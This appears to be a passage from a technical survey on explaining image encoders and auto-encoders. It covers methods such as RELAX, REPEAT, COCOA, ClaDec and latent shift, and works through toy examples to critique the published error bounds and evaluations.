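When pixel 3 disappears from the example, this cosine similarity falls from 1 to 2/(√2 × 2) ≈ 0.71, so it catches the change. A plain gradient would still miss it. The similarity is at its maximum when the image is unaltered, and the gradient at a maximum is zero for every pixel. RELAX therefore makes large changes, using random masks as RISE does. It switches the cells of a 7 × 7 grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid smoothly, crops it at a random position to the size of the image, and multiplies the image by the result. A pixel's score is the average similarity, weighted by how visible the mask $m^n$ left that pixel:

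$$R_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} s(x, m^n \odot x)\, m^n_i$$

The code that Wickstrøm and colleagues ran divides by the sum of the pixel's mask values rather than by $N$, so a pixel does not get a lower score just because it was hidden more often by chance.

In the three-pixel example, suppose each pixel is visible half the time. Pixel 1 is already black, so only the other two matter.

| Visible | Code | Cosine similarity to (1, 1) |
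|---|---|---|
| Pixels 2 and 3 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Pixel 2 only | (0, 2) | 0.71 |
| Pixel 3 only | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | Undefined; counted as 0 |

Averaging over the masks that show each pixel gives 0.85 for pixel 2, 0.50 for pixel 3 and 0.43 for pixel 1. The order is right, but pixel 1 scores 0.43, the average over all masks, even though it has no effect. A RELAX score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores in the same image.

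Cosine similarity also has a limitation, because it ignores the code's length. Halving the brightness of the image halves the code to (0.5, 0.5) but leaves the similarity at 1. Wickstrøm and colleagues argue that direction carries most of the meaning in a network's embeddings, and many self-supervised encoders learn from a loss that uses only direction. The argument is weaker for an auto-encoder's bottleneck, because the decoder also receives the length and can turn (1, 1) and (2, 2) into different images.

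They also tried Euclidean distance, which registers changes in both the direction and the length of the code. They tested an encoder trained with labels on 100 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with annotated objects. The highest-scoring pixel fell on an object 85% of the time with cosine similarity and 32% with Euclidean distance, which they take as support for using direction. But distance rises as similarity falls, so it needs to be reversed before it goes into the formula, and they do not mention doing this. If they left out that step, the low result for distance would be unsurprising.

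### How many masks are enough

The masks are random, so the scores vary from run to run. Wickstrøm and colleagues derived a bound for similarities between 0 and 1. A pixel's score is off by $t$ or more with probability at most $\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

For their 3,000 masks, the formula guarantees an error below about 0.03 with probability 0.99, not below 0.01 as they state. With $\delta = 0.01$, the logarithm is about 5.3, which gives √(5.3/6,000) ≈ 0.03. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take about 26,500 masks. The journal version by Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2023) repeats the statement.

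The guaranteed error of 0.03 applies to only one pixel at a time. It rises to about 0.05 if all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image must be within the bound at once, again with probability 0.99. The bound also assumes that the code has no negative values, which is true of the output of ReLU layers. The bottleneck of a VAE has negative values, so the similarity can range from −1 to 1 and the guaranteed error for one pixel doubles to about 0.06.

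Wickstrøm and colleagues compared scores from fewer masks with an average over ten runs of 10,000 masks, and found errors well below the bound. They attribute this to the masks never hiding everything, which means similarities near 0 are rare.

Small errors can still matter, because the differences between pixels are also small. In an example from *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2025), nearly all the RELAX scores of a photograph lie between about 0.79 and 0.81, a range narrower than the error bound. The bound therefore can't show whether the map's ranking of pixels is noise. It may not be, because part of the error shifts all the scores together and leaves their order intact. A more direct check is to run the method twice with fresh masks and compare the rankings.

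### Uncertainty about a pixel's score

RELAX comes with a second map that is meant to show how uncertain each score is. It measures how much the similarity varies among the masks that show the pixel:

$$U_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big( s(x, m^n \odot x) - R_i \big)^2\, m^n_i$$

(The 2021 version defined the uncertainty as the variance of the product of similarity and mask value, which is a different quantity from the one this formula estimates. The journal version corrected the definition.)

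If we again divide by the pixel's mask values, the variance in the three-pixel example is 0.19 for pixel 1, 0.02 for pixel 2 and 0.25 for pixel 3. Pixel 3 has the highest variance because the similarity is 1 when pixel 2 is also visible and 0 when pixel 2 is hidden. Using more masks would not reduce this variance, so the map shows how much a pixel's effect depends on the rest of the image, not how accurately RELAX has estimated its score.

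Wickstrøm and colleagues also propose U-RELAX, which deletes every pixel whose variance is at or above the image's median. In the example, it would delete pixel 3, which cosine similarity had recovered.

*REPEAT* estimates how uncertain it is that a pixel is important, rather than how uncertain its score is. If the threshold for importance is 2, for example, a pixel is clearly important whether its score is 5.6 ± 0.1 or 5.6 ± 1.2, although the second score is less precise. REPEAT runs RELAX ten times with fresh masks and marks the pixels that score above the mean in each run. If a pixel is marked in a share $p$ of the runs, its uncertainty is essentially $p(1-p)$, which is 0 if the pixel is always or never marked and ¼ if it is marked half of the time.

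Each pass is weighted by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in the map. With RELAX this makes little difference, since all scores are nearly equal. With a base method whose scores spread out from zero, a pixel that passes every time at half the highest score would get $p = ½$ and so the greatest possible uncertainty.

Ten runs of 3,000 masks take a lot of computation, so the appendix of *REPEAT* (2024) derives a smaller number from the similarities observed in 1,000 photographs, which lay between 0.5 and 0.84. It states that 1,258 masks are needed for an error of 0.035 with probability 0.95, but the printed formula gives about 510. The derivation also omits the possibility that a mask value is 0, which means the products in the average range from 0 to 0.84. Correcting for this gives about 1,060 masks. *REPEAT* finally uses about 1,000 masks for an error of 0.04, which is enough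 with or without this correction.

The researchers tested the uncertainty maps by mixing ordinary photographs with satellite images, which should be less familiar to the encoder. With a ResNet50, a common convolutional network, REPEAT's total uncertainty separated the two perfectly, scoring 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. RELAX scored 0.000, which means that its variance was lower for every satellite image than for the photographs. But with small pictures of clothing and a vision transformer, REPEAT scored only 0.001. The researchers suspect that the cause is the large black backgrounds of these pictures, which REPEAT marks as unimportant with little uncertainty.

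REPEAT's uncertainty comes from the random masks, so it is best read as a measure of whether the map would look the same on another run. With enough masks, all ten maps would agree and the uncertainty would vanish for nearly every pixel, whether or not the encoder had been trained on similar images.

### Evidence for RELAX

Most of the evidence for RELAX concerns whether its maps highlight objects. On PASCAL VOC, with a ResNet50 trained on labels, RELAX's highest-scoring pixel lay on an annotated object in 86.6% of images, compared with 82.8% for the gradient. With SimCLR, the figures were 85.2% and 75.9%. Wickstrøm and colleagues also tested the encoder of a masked auto-encoder, a vision transformer that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. On that encoder, RELAX scored 74.9%, Grad-CAM 63.3% and the gradient 28.3%.

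The gradient is a weak baseline in these tests because it is the mean of the gradients of all units, so positive and negative effects cancel. The appendix of *REPEAT* has a fairer comparison that uses label-free importance for the gradient methods. There, guided backpropagation scored 0.67 on a different localisation measure with a ResNet50, close to the 0.71 of RELAX. With a vision transformer, it scored 0.34, while RELAX again scored 0.71.

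A map that misses the object can still be right if the encoder uses the background. The same problem affects the user study, in which 13 people each picked the best of six maps for each of ten photographs. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes and U-RELAX 29, but the participants chose the map that best matched their own idea of what was important in the picture. Wickstrøm and colleagues also tested faithfulness, but they removed pixels from the input of AlexNet, an image classifier, rather than from the input of the encoders that the maps explain. The test can show at most that the highlighted pixels are useful to another network.

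A case in which the correct answer is known in advance is more convincing. The histogram of oriented gradients is a hand-written algorithm that describes an image by the directions of its edges, so an explanation of its output should highlight sharp lines. When RELAX was used to explain the algorithm's output for a photograph of a cat on a staircase, it highlighted a cord running along the stairs more than the cat. For SimCLR and SwAV, another self-supervised encoder, it mainly highlighted the cat.

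### Similarity to a chosen set of images

Label-free importance and RELAX both treat every change of the code alike. A doctor who looks at an X-ray may only care about changes that make it look more normal or less so. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user specify the comparison. Their method, COCOA, takes a set of images called the corpus, $C$, and a contrast set called the foil, $F$. Its target function is the average cosine similarity to the corpus minus the average cosine similarity to the foil:

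$$g(\tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} s(\tilde{x}, c) - \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{v \in F} s(\tilde{x}, v)$$

Suppose the corpus in the three-pixel example is a single image with code (3, 0), and the foil is a single image with code (0, 2). Only the directions of these two codes matter, so the target function for a code $(z_1, z_2)$ is $(z_1 - z_2)/\|z\|$. It is 0 for the original code (1, 1). Removing pixel 3 lowers it to −1, and removing pixel 2 raises it to 1.41. Pixel 3 therefore makes the image resemble the corpus, and pixel 2 makes it resemble the foil. The inner product with the original code attributed everything to pixel 2 and nothing to pixel 3.

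Lin and colleagues show that, when every code is scaled to length 1, the target function equals the inner product of the image's code with the difference between the average corpus code and the average foil code. Apart from the scaling, this difference is the concept vector of Brocki and Chung, and it too captures any other way the two sets differ, such as a background that only the corpus images share.

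COCOA works with any attribution method. To test it, Lin and colleagues used 100 images of one class as the corpus and 1,500 random training images as the foil. They started from a blurred image, restored the highest-ranked pixels first, and recorded the probability that an embedding-based classifier assigned to the corpus class. The insertion score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, so higher is better. The table lists results for images that belong to the corpus class.

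| Attribution method and target function | Bone X-rays | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, label-free | 0.631 | 0.403 | 0.362 |
| Integrated gradients, COCOA | 0.807 | 0.386 | 0.422 |
| RISE, label-free (RELAX) | 0.704 | 0.630 | 0.396 |
| RISE, COCOA | 0.840 | 0.663 | 0.456 |
| Random ranking | 0.624 | 0.329 | 0.269 |

The label-free rows use cosine similarity to the original code. On the X-rays, which a network had learned to sort into normal and abnormal, label-free integrated gradients barely beat a random ranking, and COCOA improved on them greatly. Adding only a foil raised the score to 0.690 and using only a corpus raised it to 0.653, so neither set was enough by itself. This may be because any two X-rays have a lot in common, and the foil cancels whatever the corpus shares with X-rays in general.

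On CIFAR-10, COCOA was slightly worse with integrated gradients, though the confidence intervals overlap. In the reverse test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first, it was slightly better. With RISE, it performed best on all three datasets. COCOA should have some advantage, because the test measures the probability of a class and COCOA had 100 examples of that class, while the label-free methods had none.

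The comparison is most useful for questions that the label-free methods cannot answer, such as which parts of an abnormal X-ray look normal. When the corpus came from the other class, COCOA with integrated gradients scored 0.647 on the X-rays, against 0.394 for the label-free version and 0.406 for a random ranking. A corpus of one image can work well, and increasing its size beyond 20 images made little difference. Lin and colleagues warn that COCOA cannot explain similarity to a corpus the encoder has learned nothing about. The software still draws a map in that case, so it makes sense to check first whether the codes separate the corpus from the foil at all.

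### Encoders with different training tasks

Maps of the whole code let researchers compare encoders whose units do not correspond. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained auto-encoders on MNIST for three tasks: reproducing the digit, removing noise, and filling in a missing part. They also trained a classifier and used the layer before its output as the code. They then computed label-free Gradient SHAP maps for the same test images with each encoder and correlated the maps across encoders.

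The average correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that the places where two people look in an image correlate about as strongly. The classifier's maps correlated with those of the auto-encoders (0.32 to 0.44) about as strongly as the auto-encoders' maps correlated with one another (0.31 to 0.39).

They conclude that encoders with different training tasks are not interchangeable. The correlations are low, but the experiment does not show that the task is the cause. They averaged over five runs but did not report how well the maps of two encoders trained on the same task with different random seeds correlate. If that correlation were also around 0.4, the task would explain little. The reported correlations may even overstate the agreement, because with a black baseline every background pixel scores zero in every map, which alone makes two maps of the same digit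 look alike.

### Explaining a code by training examples

A local explanation can also point to training images instead of pixels. The simplest way is to list the training images whose codes are nearest to the code being explained. SimplEx, an earlier method by Crabbé and colleagues, instead chooses non-negative weights that sum to 1 and bring the weighted average of the training codes as close as possible to that code. If the training codes include (2, 0) and (0, 2), equal weights on these two reproduce (1, 1) exactly. Rotating the codes affects neither method, because both depend only on distances.

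Influence functions ask what would have happened without a particular training image. If $L$ is the training loss and $\theta$ the weights of the network, the estimated rise in the loss on image $x$ after removing training image $x^n$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\, \nabla_\theta L(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x^n)$$

where $N$ is now the number of training images. The last gradient describes how $x^n$ pulls on the weights, the first describes how the loss on $x$ responds to the weights, and $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for its curvature. A related method, TracIn, avoids $H$ by adding up products of the two gradients at several points during training.

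An auto-encoder's loss also depends on the decoder, which users often discard after training. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore take the gradients only with respect to the encoder's weights. This assumes that the decoder would stay the same if the training image were missing. Retraining without the image would change both the encoder and the decoder, so the restricted score does not estimate how retraining would change the code. The method also has no obvious version for losses like SimCLR's, which depend on pairs of images.

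Crabbé and van der Schaar found that the highest-ranked training images showed the same class as the test image far more often than the lowest-ranked ones did, and that methods based on distances usually beat those based on the loss. However, this tests similarity rather than influence. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports a more direct test for image generators, in which the researchers retrained the generator without the images that each method had selected. The images that looked similar according to a standard embedding were not necessarily the ones whose removal mattered. Nearest neighbours therefore show which images have similar codes, but do not identify the training images that caused this similarity.

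The lists of examples differed between encoders even more than the maps did. In the MNIST comparison, the importance scores of training images correlated at 0.10 to 0.12 between auto-encoders and at 0.06 to 0.07 between auto-encoders and the classifier. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest that the second correlation is lower because the classifier groups digits by label, and the auto-encoders are trained without labels. The difference between the two correlations is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is tentative.

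### Embeddings of large vision models

Using thousands of masks per image takes a lot of compute when the encoder is large. In *Finding NEM-U*, Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024) train a second network to produce the explanation mask for an embedding directly. They report that this method is faster than earlier ones and gives simpler maps while locating objects accurately.

CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and text, is trained to give an image and a fitting caption similar embeddings, so a caption can replace the corpus. Lin and colleagues used captions made of "This is a photo of a" followed by a noun. They could highlight either the bicycle or the car in the same photograph when the foil was a set of captions for the 100 object classes of the CIFAR-100 image collection. With a single other noun as the foil, they could pick out a dog as opposed to a cat. They used 20,000 masks per image.

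Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, replace the masks with noise inside the network. For each position in a chosen layer, they learn a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the activation $a$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z = \lambda a + \sigma (1 - \lambda)\, \varepsilon$$

The method adjusts $\lambda$ to keep the image's embedding close to the caption's while letting as little information as possible through the layer. The positions that stay free of noise form the map. This applies the information bottleneck principle to an already trained network.

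The embeddings of related words overlap, so a map for one object can also highlight another. Bilgiç (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, therefore removes what the caption's embedding shares with related concepts before computing the map. The similarity between caption and image also depends on both inputs at once, so *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses a generalisation of integrated gradients that scores pairs of words and image patches.

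For self-supervised vision transformers, which have no captions, *HiLRP* (2026) explains the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a photograph and its mirror image, using relevance propagation to trace it back to the pixels. Because cosine similarity does not change when an embedding is scaled, the relevance scores would sum to zero. *HiLRP* avoids this by treating the embedding lengths in the denominator as constants.

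When the lengths are constant, the target is again an inner product with a fixed embedding, this time the mirror image's. The scores still have a meaningful total, but a pixel that moves the embedding at right angles to the mirror image's embedding can score zero, as pixel 3 did in the three-pixel example.

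## Using the decoder to show what a code keeps and discards

An attribution map shows which part of an image affects a code, but not what the code records about that part. If the map highlights the edge of a galaxy, the unit being explained could represent the galaxy's length, tilt or brightness. A decoder helps to tell these apart because it turns a change in the code into a change in an image, which a person can inspect.

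### Changing one latent unit at a time

The simplest use of a decoder is latent traversal, which means encoding an image, changing one latent unit while keeping the others fixed, and decoding the result. The output should be compared with the image decoded from the unchanged code rather than with the input image, because the auto-encoder's blur would otherwise look like an effect of the unit.

Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, works through an example with 1,500 images of galaxies. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels, and the auto-encoder reduces these 4,096 numbers to 32 latent units. A ReLU at the end of the encoder keeps all of them at zero or above. In the code of one elongated galaxy, the largest values are 2.9 for unit 1 and 2.0 for unit 16. Ting multiplies one of these by a factor $c$ of 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 and decodes:

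$$\hat{x}_k(c) = D(z_1, \dots, c\, z_k, \dots, z_{32})$$

The changes affect the galaxy's length, width and brightness as well as the background level, so these units have no obvious name. The galaxy stays recognisable throughout because the other 31 values still describe it.

Ting also decodes codes in which one unit is 1 or 10 and all the others are zero. The results are compact or elongated blobs on a mottled background, and at 10 the background has even more structure. It is tempting to read these pictures as a list of parts that add up to a galaxy. That would be correct for principal component analysis, where each unit adds the same pattern regardless of the others. In a nonlinear decoder, the effect of a unit depends on the rest of the code. Suppose the brightness of one pixel is

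$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 2)$$

and a real galaxy has the code (3, 2). The pixel's brightness is 3, and removing unit 1 lowers it to 0. But if we decode (1, 0), the pixel is also 0, as if unit 1 had nothing to do with it. Training adjusts the decoder only for codes that the encoder produces from training images, so its output for a code far from all of these is largely an accident.

Scaling a real code is safer, but it can also produce a code unlike that of any real image. Doubling unit 1 takes it from 2.9 to 5.8, which may be higher than its value for any galaxy in the collection. Two units can also have values that are normal separately but never occur together. Keeping the unit within the range it covers among images with similar codes is a sensible precaution.

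Even a careful traversal describes only the decoder. For example, if every training image has two equally bright pixels, the encoder can read only the first, $z = x_1$, and the decoder can output $(z, z)$, which reconstructs every training image perfectly. A traversal changes both pixels, although the encoder ignores the second. The encoder's gradient map, (1, 0), would show this. Reconstructing an unusual image also shows it, because the image (1, 0) comes back as (1, 1).

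A traversal also cannot show details that the code has lost. Ting measured sharpness as the average brightness difference between neighbouring pixels. For 300 test galaxies, this average was 0.0205 in the originals and 0.0118 in the reconstructions. Part of the missing sharpness is noise, but the reconstructions also lose fine structure.

### Decoding a classifier's layer

A classifier has no decoder, but we can train one for it. In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) call this method ClaDec. They freeze a trained classifier, choose a layer, and train a decoder to reproduce the input image from that layer's activations. The classifier up to that layer then acts as the encoder of an auto-encoder.

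A blurred result could mean that the classifier discarded the details or that the decoder cannot produce them. Schneider and Vlachos therefore train a reference auto-encoder with the same architecture, whose encoder learns to reconstruct images rather than to classify them. The user compares the original with both reconstructions. If a stripe is missing from both, the decoder may be the cause. If it is missing only from the classifier's reconstruction, Schneider and Vlachos attribute the loss to the classifier.

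In a linear example, images have two uncorrelated features, with variances 4 and 1, and each encoder has a single unit. The reference encoder keeps the first feature, because that leaves an average squared error of only 1. The encoder of a classifier that uses only the second feature keeps the second instead, which leaves an error of 4. Its reconstruction is worse overall but better for the feature the classifier uses.

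With handbags from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, neither reconstruction recovered detailed textures. The reference reconstruction kept the shades of grey fairly well, while the classifier's had more uniform greys and a more typical handbag shape. This suggests that the classifier does not need the exact shades. The journal version, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), follows a handwritten 9 that a network misclassified as a 7. Three layers from the end, the reconstruction still resembled a 9 with a slightly open loop. The opening then widened, and the reconstruction from the last layer was a clear 7. The sequence indicates roughly where in the network the mistake arose.

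These pictures are easy to overinterpret because of how the decoder learns. Under squared error, the best possible output for activations $h$ is the average of all training images that produce them:

$$D(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid L(x) = h\,]$$

Here $L(x)$ stands for the layer's activations. If half of the handbags with the same activations are black and half are white, the decoder outputs a grey one. When the researchers decoded only 2% of the units in the last convolutional layer, some reconstructions were faint overlays of sneakers and trousers, because the decoder averaged classes that those units could not separate.

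The average also fills in whatever usually accompanies the retained features, like the second pixel in the example above. In one misclassified photograph from CIFAR-100, a Black girl with fluffy hair became a white woman in the last layer's reconstruction. The hair had changed one layer before the skin colour. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* interprets this as a sign that the classifier does not pick up less common looks. However, the white woman reflects which training images had similar activations, not something the classifier detected. Conversely, a correctly reconstructed feature may appear only because it is typical.

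The reference controls for what the decoder can produce, but not for how difficult the classifier's activations are to decode. The reference encoder learns with its decoder and can arrange its code to suit the decoder, whereas the classifier's activations are fixed. A feature missing from the reconstruction may therefore still be present in the activations, in a form that the decoder did not learn to use.

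To test whether the reconstructions reflect the classifier, Schneider and Vlachos trained new classifiers on them. In the first version, with the ten numbers of the last layer on Fashion-MNIST, a new classifier reached an accuracy of 0.904 on the classifier's reconstructions and 0.845 on the reference's, although the reference had about a quarter of the reconstruction loss. The journal version repeated the test with larger networks and did not find this advantage at the last layer:

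| Dataset and network | Last layer, classifier | Last layer, reference | One layer earlier, classifier | One layer earlier, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.918 | 0.921 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.935 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.389 | 0.508 | 0.602 | 0.532 |

On MNIST, the classifier's reconstructions did slightly better at both layers. At the second-to-last layer, they did better in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. The test mostly fails at the last layer, which is awkward because that layer is closest to the classifier's decision.

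Accuracy is also a doubtful measure. A classifier's activations contain information about the class it predicts, and a decoder can put that information into the picture in a form that only another network can use. As an extreme case, the researchers trained the decoder solely to make the classifier give the correct answer. The resulting pictures were unrecognisable, yet a new VGG classifier reached an accuracy of 0.903 on them, compared with 0.882 on recognisable reconstructions.

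An untrained network can preserve much of an image in its layers without using any of it to classify the image. In one experiment, a clothing classifier with random weights was right 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. Its activations still allowed better reconstructions (a loss of 5.4) than those of the same network after 64 rounds of training (6.1). The reference had a loss of about 3.3. A feature in a ClaDec reconstruction is therefore available to the later layers, but they may not use it.

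*Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* tests which part of the input matters by covering a square of the image with grey and measuring how much the reconstruction changes there. This works poorly for early layers, which pass on nearly everything. For a photograph of a mouse on a white background, the background scored highest and the mouse lowest, only because grey differs more from white than from the darker animal.

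### Flipping the bits of a discrete code

ClaDec shows the activations as they are, but to find out which of their features affect the prediction, we have to change them. In *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2022) compress a classifier's last hidden layer with a discrete VAE, whose latent units are bits. They flip bits in this code and decode it into altered activations. The classifier's final layer turns these into a new prediction, and a separately trained image generator turns them into a picture.

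They tested this on CelebA with a separate classifier for each attribute. Flipping the code changed the prediction for 98.9% of images for "smiling", 97.1% for "attractive" and 92.1% for "big lips". These results are meaningful only if the compressed activations still work like the originals. Without any flips, the predictions matched the originals for 98.1%, 96.0% and 89.7% of images respectively, so the explanation of "big lips" is based on a noticeably altered classifier.

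The generated faces suggested that the smile classifier relied on gender. To check that the method can detect such a bias, Gat and colleagues trained two more smile classifiers. In the first training set, most smiling faces were women and most unsmiling faces were men. The second set reversed this. The pictures generated for smiling faces looked feminine with the first classifier and masculine with the second, and the reverse was true for unsmiling faces.

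However, the generator might rely on different activations than the classifier does. For example, an activation could determine the hair in the picture without affecting the prediction. Gat and colleagues therefore measure how sensitive the generator and the classifier are to each activation, and reward the generator for having a similar pattern of sensitivities. The cosine similarity between the two patterns rose from 0.43 to 0.84 for "smiling". Because the training rewarded this similarity directly, the increase alone is weak evidence of a better explanation. In one example, flipping the code of a face without a smile produced a smile with visible teeth only when the generator was trained with this reward.

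They also edited real photographs with StyleCLIP, an image editor that follows text instructions. Changing the apparent gender raised one person's smile score from 0.05 to 0.58 and lowered another's from 0.82 to 0.03. This test doesn't rely on their own generator, but it assumes that the editor does not change the mouth, which is hard to guarantee when it redraws a face.

### From pixels to units to the prediction

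A classifier that takes an auto-encoder's code as input can use only what the code contains. Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, train a VAE with ten latent units and extra pressure towards disentanglement, freeze its encoder, and train a small classifier on the units' means. They compute three attributions: from the pixels to the prediction, from the pixels to each unit, and from the units to the prediction. Traversals suggest what each unit represents.

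For plain gradients, the map from pixels to prediction is a weighted sum of the units' maps, like Brocki and Chung's concept map, except that the weights are the classifier's gradients. Suppose a pixel raises units 1 and 2 equally, and the classifier's output rises with unit 1 and falls just as fast with unit 2. The two effects cancel in the combined map, so the pixel scores zero, but the separate attributions show both. Klein and colleagues mainly use occlusion and expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many baselines. Their maps do not combine in this simple way, but the reason for separating the steps is the same.

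They first gave each of three handwritten digits its own colour, which created a shortcut for the classifier. The VAE encoded colour in unit 7, and the classifier used almost nothing else. Because colour and shape always changed together, unit 7 also contained most of the information about the digit's shape. The attribution to unit 7 therefore could not show whether the classifier relied on colour or shape. Testing on new combinations of colour and digit could show this, and accuracy on those combinations improved when the training data included some digits in other colours.

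The medical example involves a shortcut that occurs naturally in the data. Klein and colleagues used cross-sectional scans of the retina from healthy people and patients with one of three diseases. Many scans have cut edges that look almost the same in every scan of a given patient, so a network could use them to recognise the patient and thereby the disease. In a healthy person's scan, the map from pixels to prediction highlighted the top and bottom of the image, which seemed to confirm that the classifier used these edges. Traversals showed the cut edges mainly in unit 5, along with rotation. But the classifier relied most on unit 2, which followed the contrast of the outer retinal layer, and unit 3, which followed the curvature of the retina. Klein and colleagues conclude that the classifier did not use the shortcut, and that cropping the scans to remove it could have done harm.

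The conclusion is plausible for that scan but hard to extend to others. Unit 1 also contained some of the cut edge, mixed with many other features. In a scan with a large cut, the traversals of several units became harder to recognise, so unit 5 is not equivalent to the cut edge.

The separate steps were also useful when the classifier mistook a photograph of a harmless mole for melanoma. The map from pixels to prediction was spread almost evenly over the image. The units for skin brightness and mole size contributed most to the mistake, and a map of pixels could hardly have distinguished these two properties.

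This transparency comes with lower accuracy. On the retina scans, with labels for about 2% of the images, the classifier on the frozen encoder had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 59.7% without the extra pressure towards disentanglement and 54.8% with some. When the researchers let the same encoder adapt to the task, balanced accuracy rose to 82.8%. The explanation applies to the less accurate classifier, and the more accurate one may use different features.

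### Moving the code along a classifier's gradient

Hospitals usually want to explain a classifier that already exists. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, combine such a classifier $f$ with an auto-encoder that they trained separately. They encode a chest X-ray as $z = E(x)$, move the code in the direction that changes the classifier's output fastest, and decode:

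$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\, \frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

A negative $\lambda$ lowers the prediction, so for a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, the heart should shrink in the decoded image. Decoding several values of $\lambda$ gives the frames of a short animation. A heat map summarises the animation by showing, for each pixel, the largest difference between any frame and the unshifted reconstruction.

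The result is meant as a counterfactual, an altered image that shows what would have changed the prediction. Strictly, a counterfactual should move the prediction from one class to the other. Cohen and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that the prediction falls by 30%, which can leave a confident prediction in the same class.

The decoder is meant to prevent changes that affect the classifier but mean nothing to a person. Adding the classifier's gradient directly to the pixels would be an adversarial attack, which can change the prediction with almost invisible noise. A very wide bottleneck brings this problem back. If $E$ and $D$ were identity functions, the auto-encoder would copy every image perfectly and the formula would become $x + \lambda\, \partial f / \partial x$, which is the same attack. Cohen and colleagues found that large bottlenecks produced spotty changes, while smaller ones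 changed the size of the heart. If the bottleneck was too small, fine details such as the ribs disappeared. They chose 4,608 latent units.

The latent-shift heat maps overlapped with the regions that experts had marked about as well as gradient maps did. Larger bottlenecks gave higher overlap but worse-looking animations, so overlap is a poor guide to choosing a bottleneck size. In another test, the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end. The latent-shift maps stopped resembling their originals faster than the maps from the three gradient methods did, so the latent-shift maps depend on the classifier and not just on the auto-encoder.

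In the most practical test, two radiologists with 2 and 12 years of experience reviewed 240 X-rays for which the classifier had predicted one of six conditions. Half of the predictions were wrong. Each radiologist saw every case twice, once with three gradient maps and once with the latent shift animation and its heat map, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. Confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher with latent shift than with the gradient maps (p = 0.01). Confidence in wrong predictions was also 0.04 points higher, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.57).

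The radiologists became slightly more trusting of correct predictions but no better at spotting mistakes. Cohen and colleagues say this raises concerns about overconfidence, although some of the apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays*, a 2023 abstract on the same study, breaks the results down by condition. The results were best for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. The classifier sometimes mistook an implanted port for a mass, and the animation made this obvious by shrinking the port. These differences are suggestive at most, because there were only 40 X-rays per condition.

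### Features that the auto-encoder discards

The port was visible in the animation because the auto-encoder could reproduce it. Cohen and colleagues warn that a decoder that is not expressive enough will not represent the classifier's features correctly. The animation could then look convincing but show the wrong reason for the classifier's prediction.

Take an X-ray of three pixels, (1, 1, 1), in which the third pixel is a small printed marker. The auto-encoder keeps the first two pixels and always reconstructs the third as 0. The classifier's score is

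$$f(x) = x_1 + 5x_3$$

so it is 6 for the X-ray but only 1 for the reconstruction (1, 1, 0). The gradient with respect to the code is (1, 0). With $\lambda = -1$, latent shift removes the first pixel and the score falls from 1 to 0. The animation seems to explain the prediction completely, but the marker, which contributed five sixths of the score, never appears.

Klein and colleagues met this problem with real X-rays, in a COVID-19 dataset where other researchers had found that networks use small markers in the images as a shortcut. The markers were too small for the VAE, so none of the latent units captured them. Multipath attribution would still correctly describe a classifier that receives only the code, because that classifier cannot use markers the code lacks. Latent shift explains a classifier that receives the whole image and could use the markers, so omitting them would be misleading.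 The radiologists generally thought that the classifier was using the correct features, but the omission limits what their judgement can establish, because they could assess only the features they were shown.

A first check is to run the classifier on both the original and the reconstruction. In the example, the drop from 6 to 1 is a clear warning. But similar scores can be misleading. If the classifier computed $\max(x_1, x_3)$, both scores would be 1, even though the marker alone would suffice for the original prediction.

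A better check is to apply the decoded change to the original image:

$$x + D(z_\lambda) - D(z)$$

This keeps everything the auto-encoder discarded. The altered X-ray is now (0, 1, 1). The score falls only from 6 to 5 with the first classifier and does not fall at all with the second, so both results show that the animation left something out. The method works less well when an object moves or shrinks, because fine details from its old outline remain and may affect the classifier.

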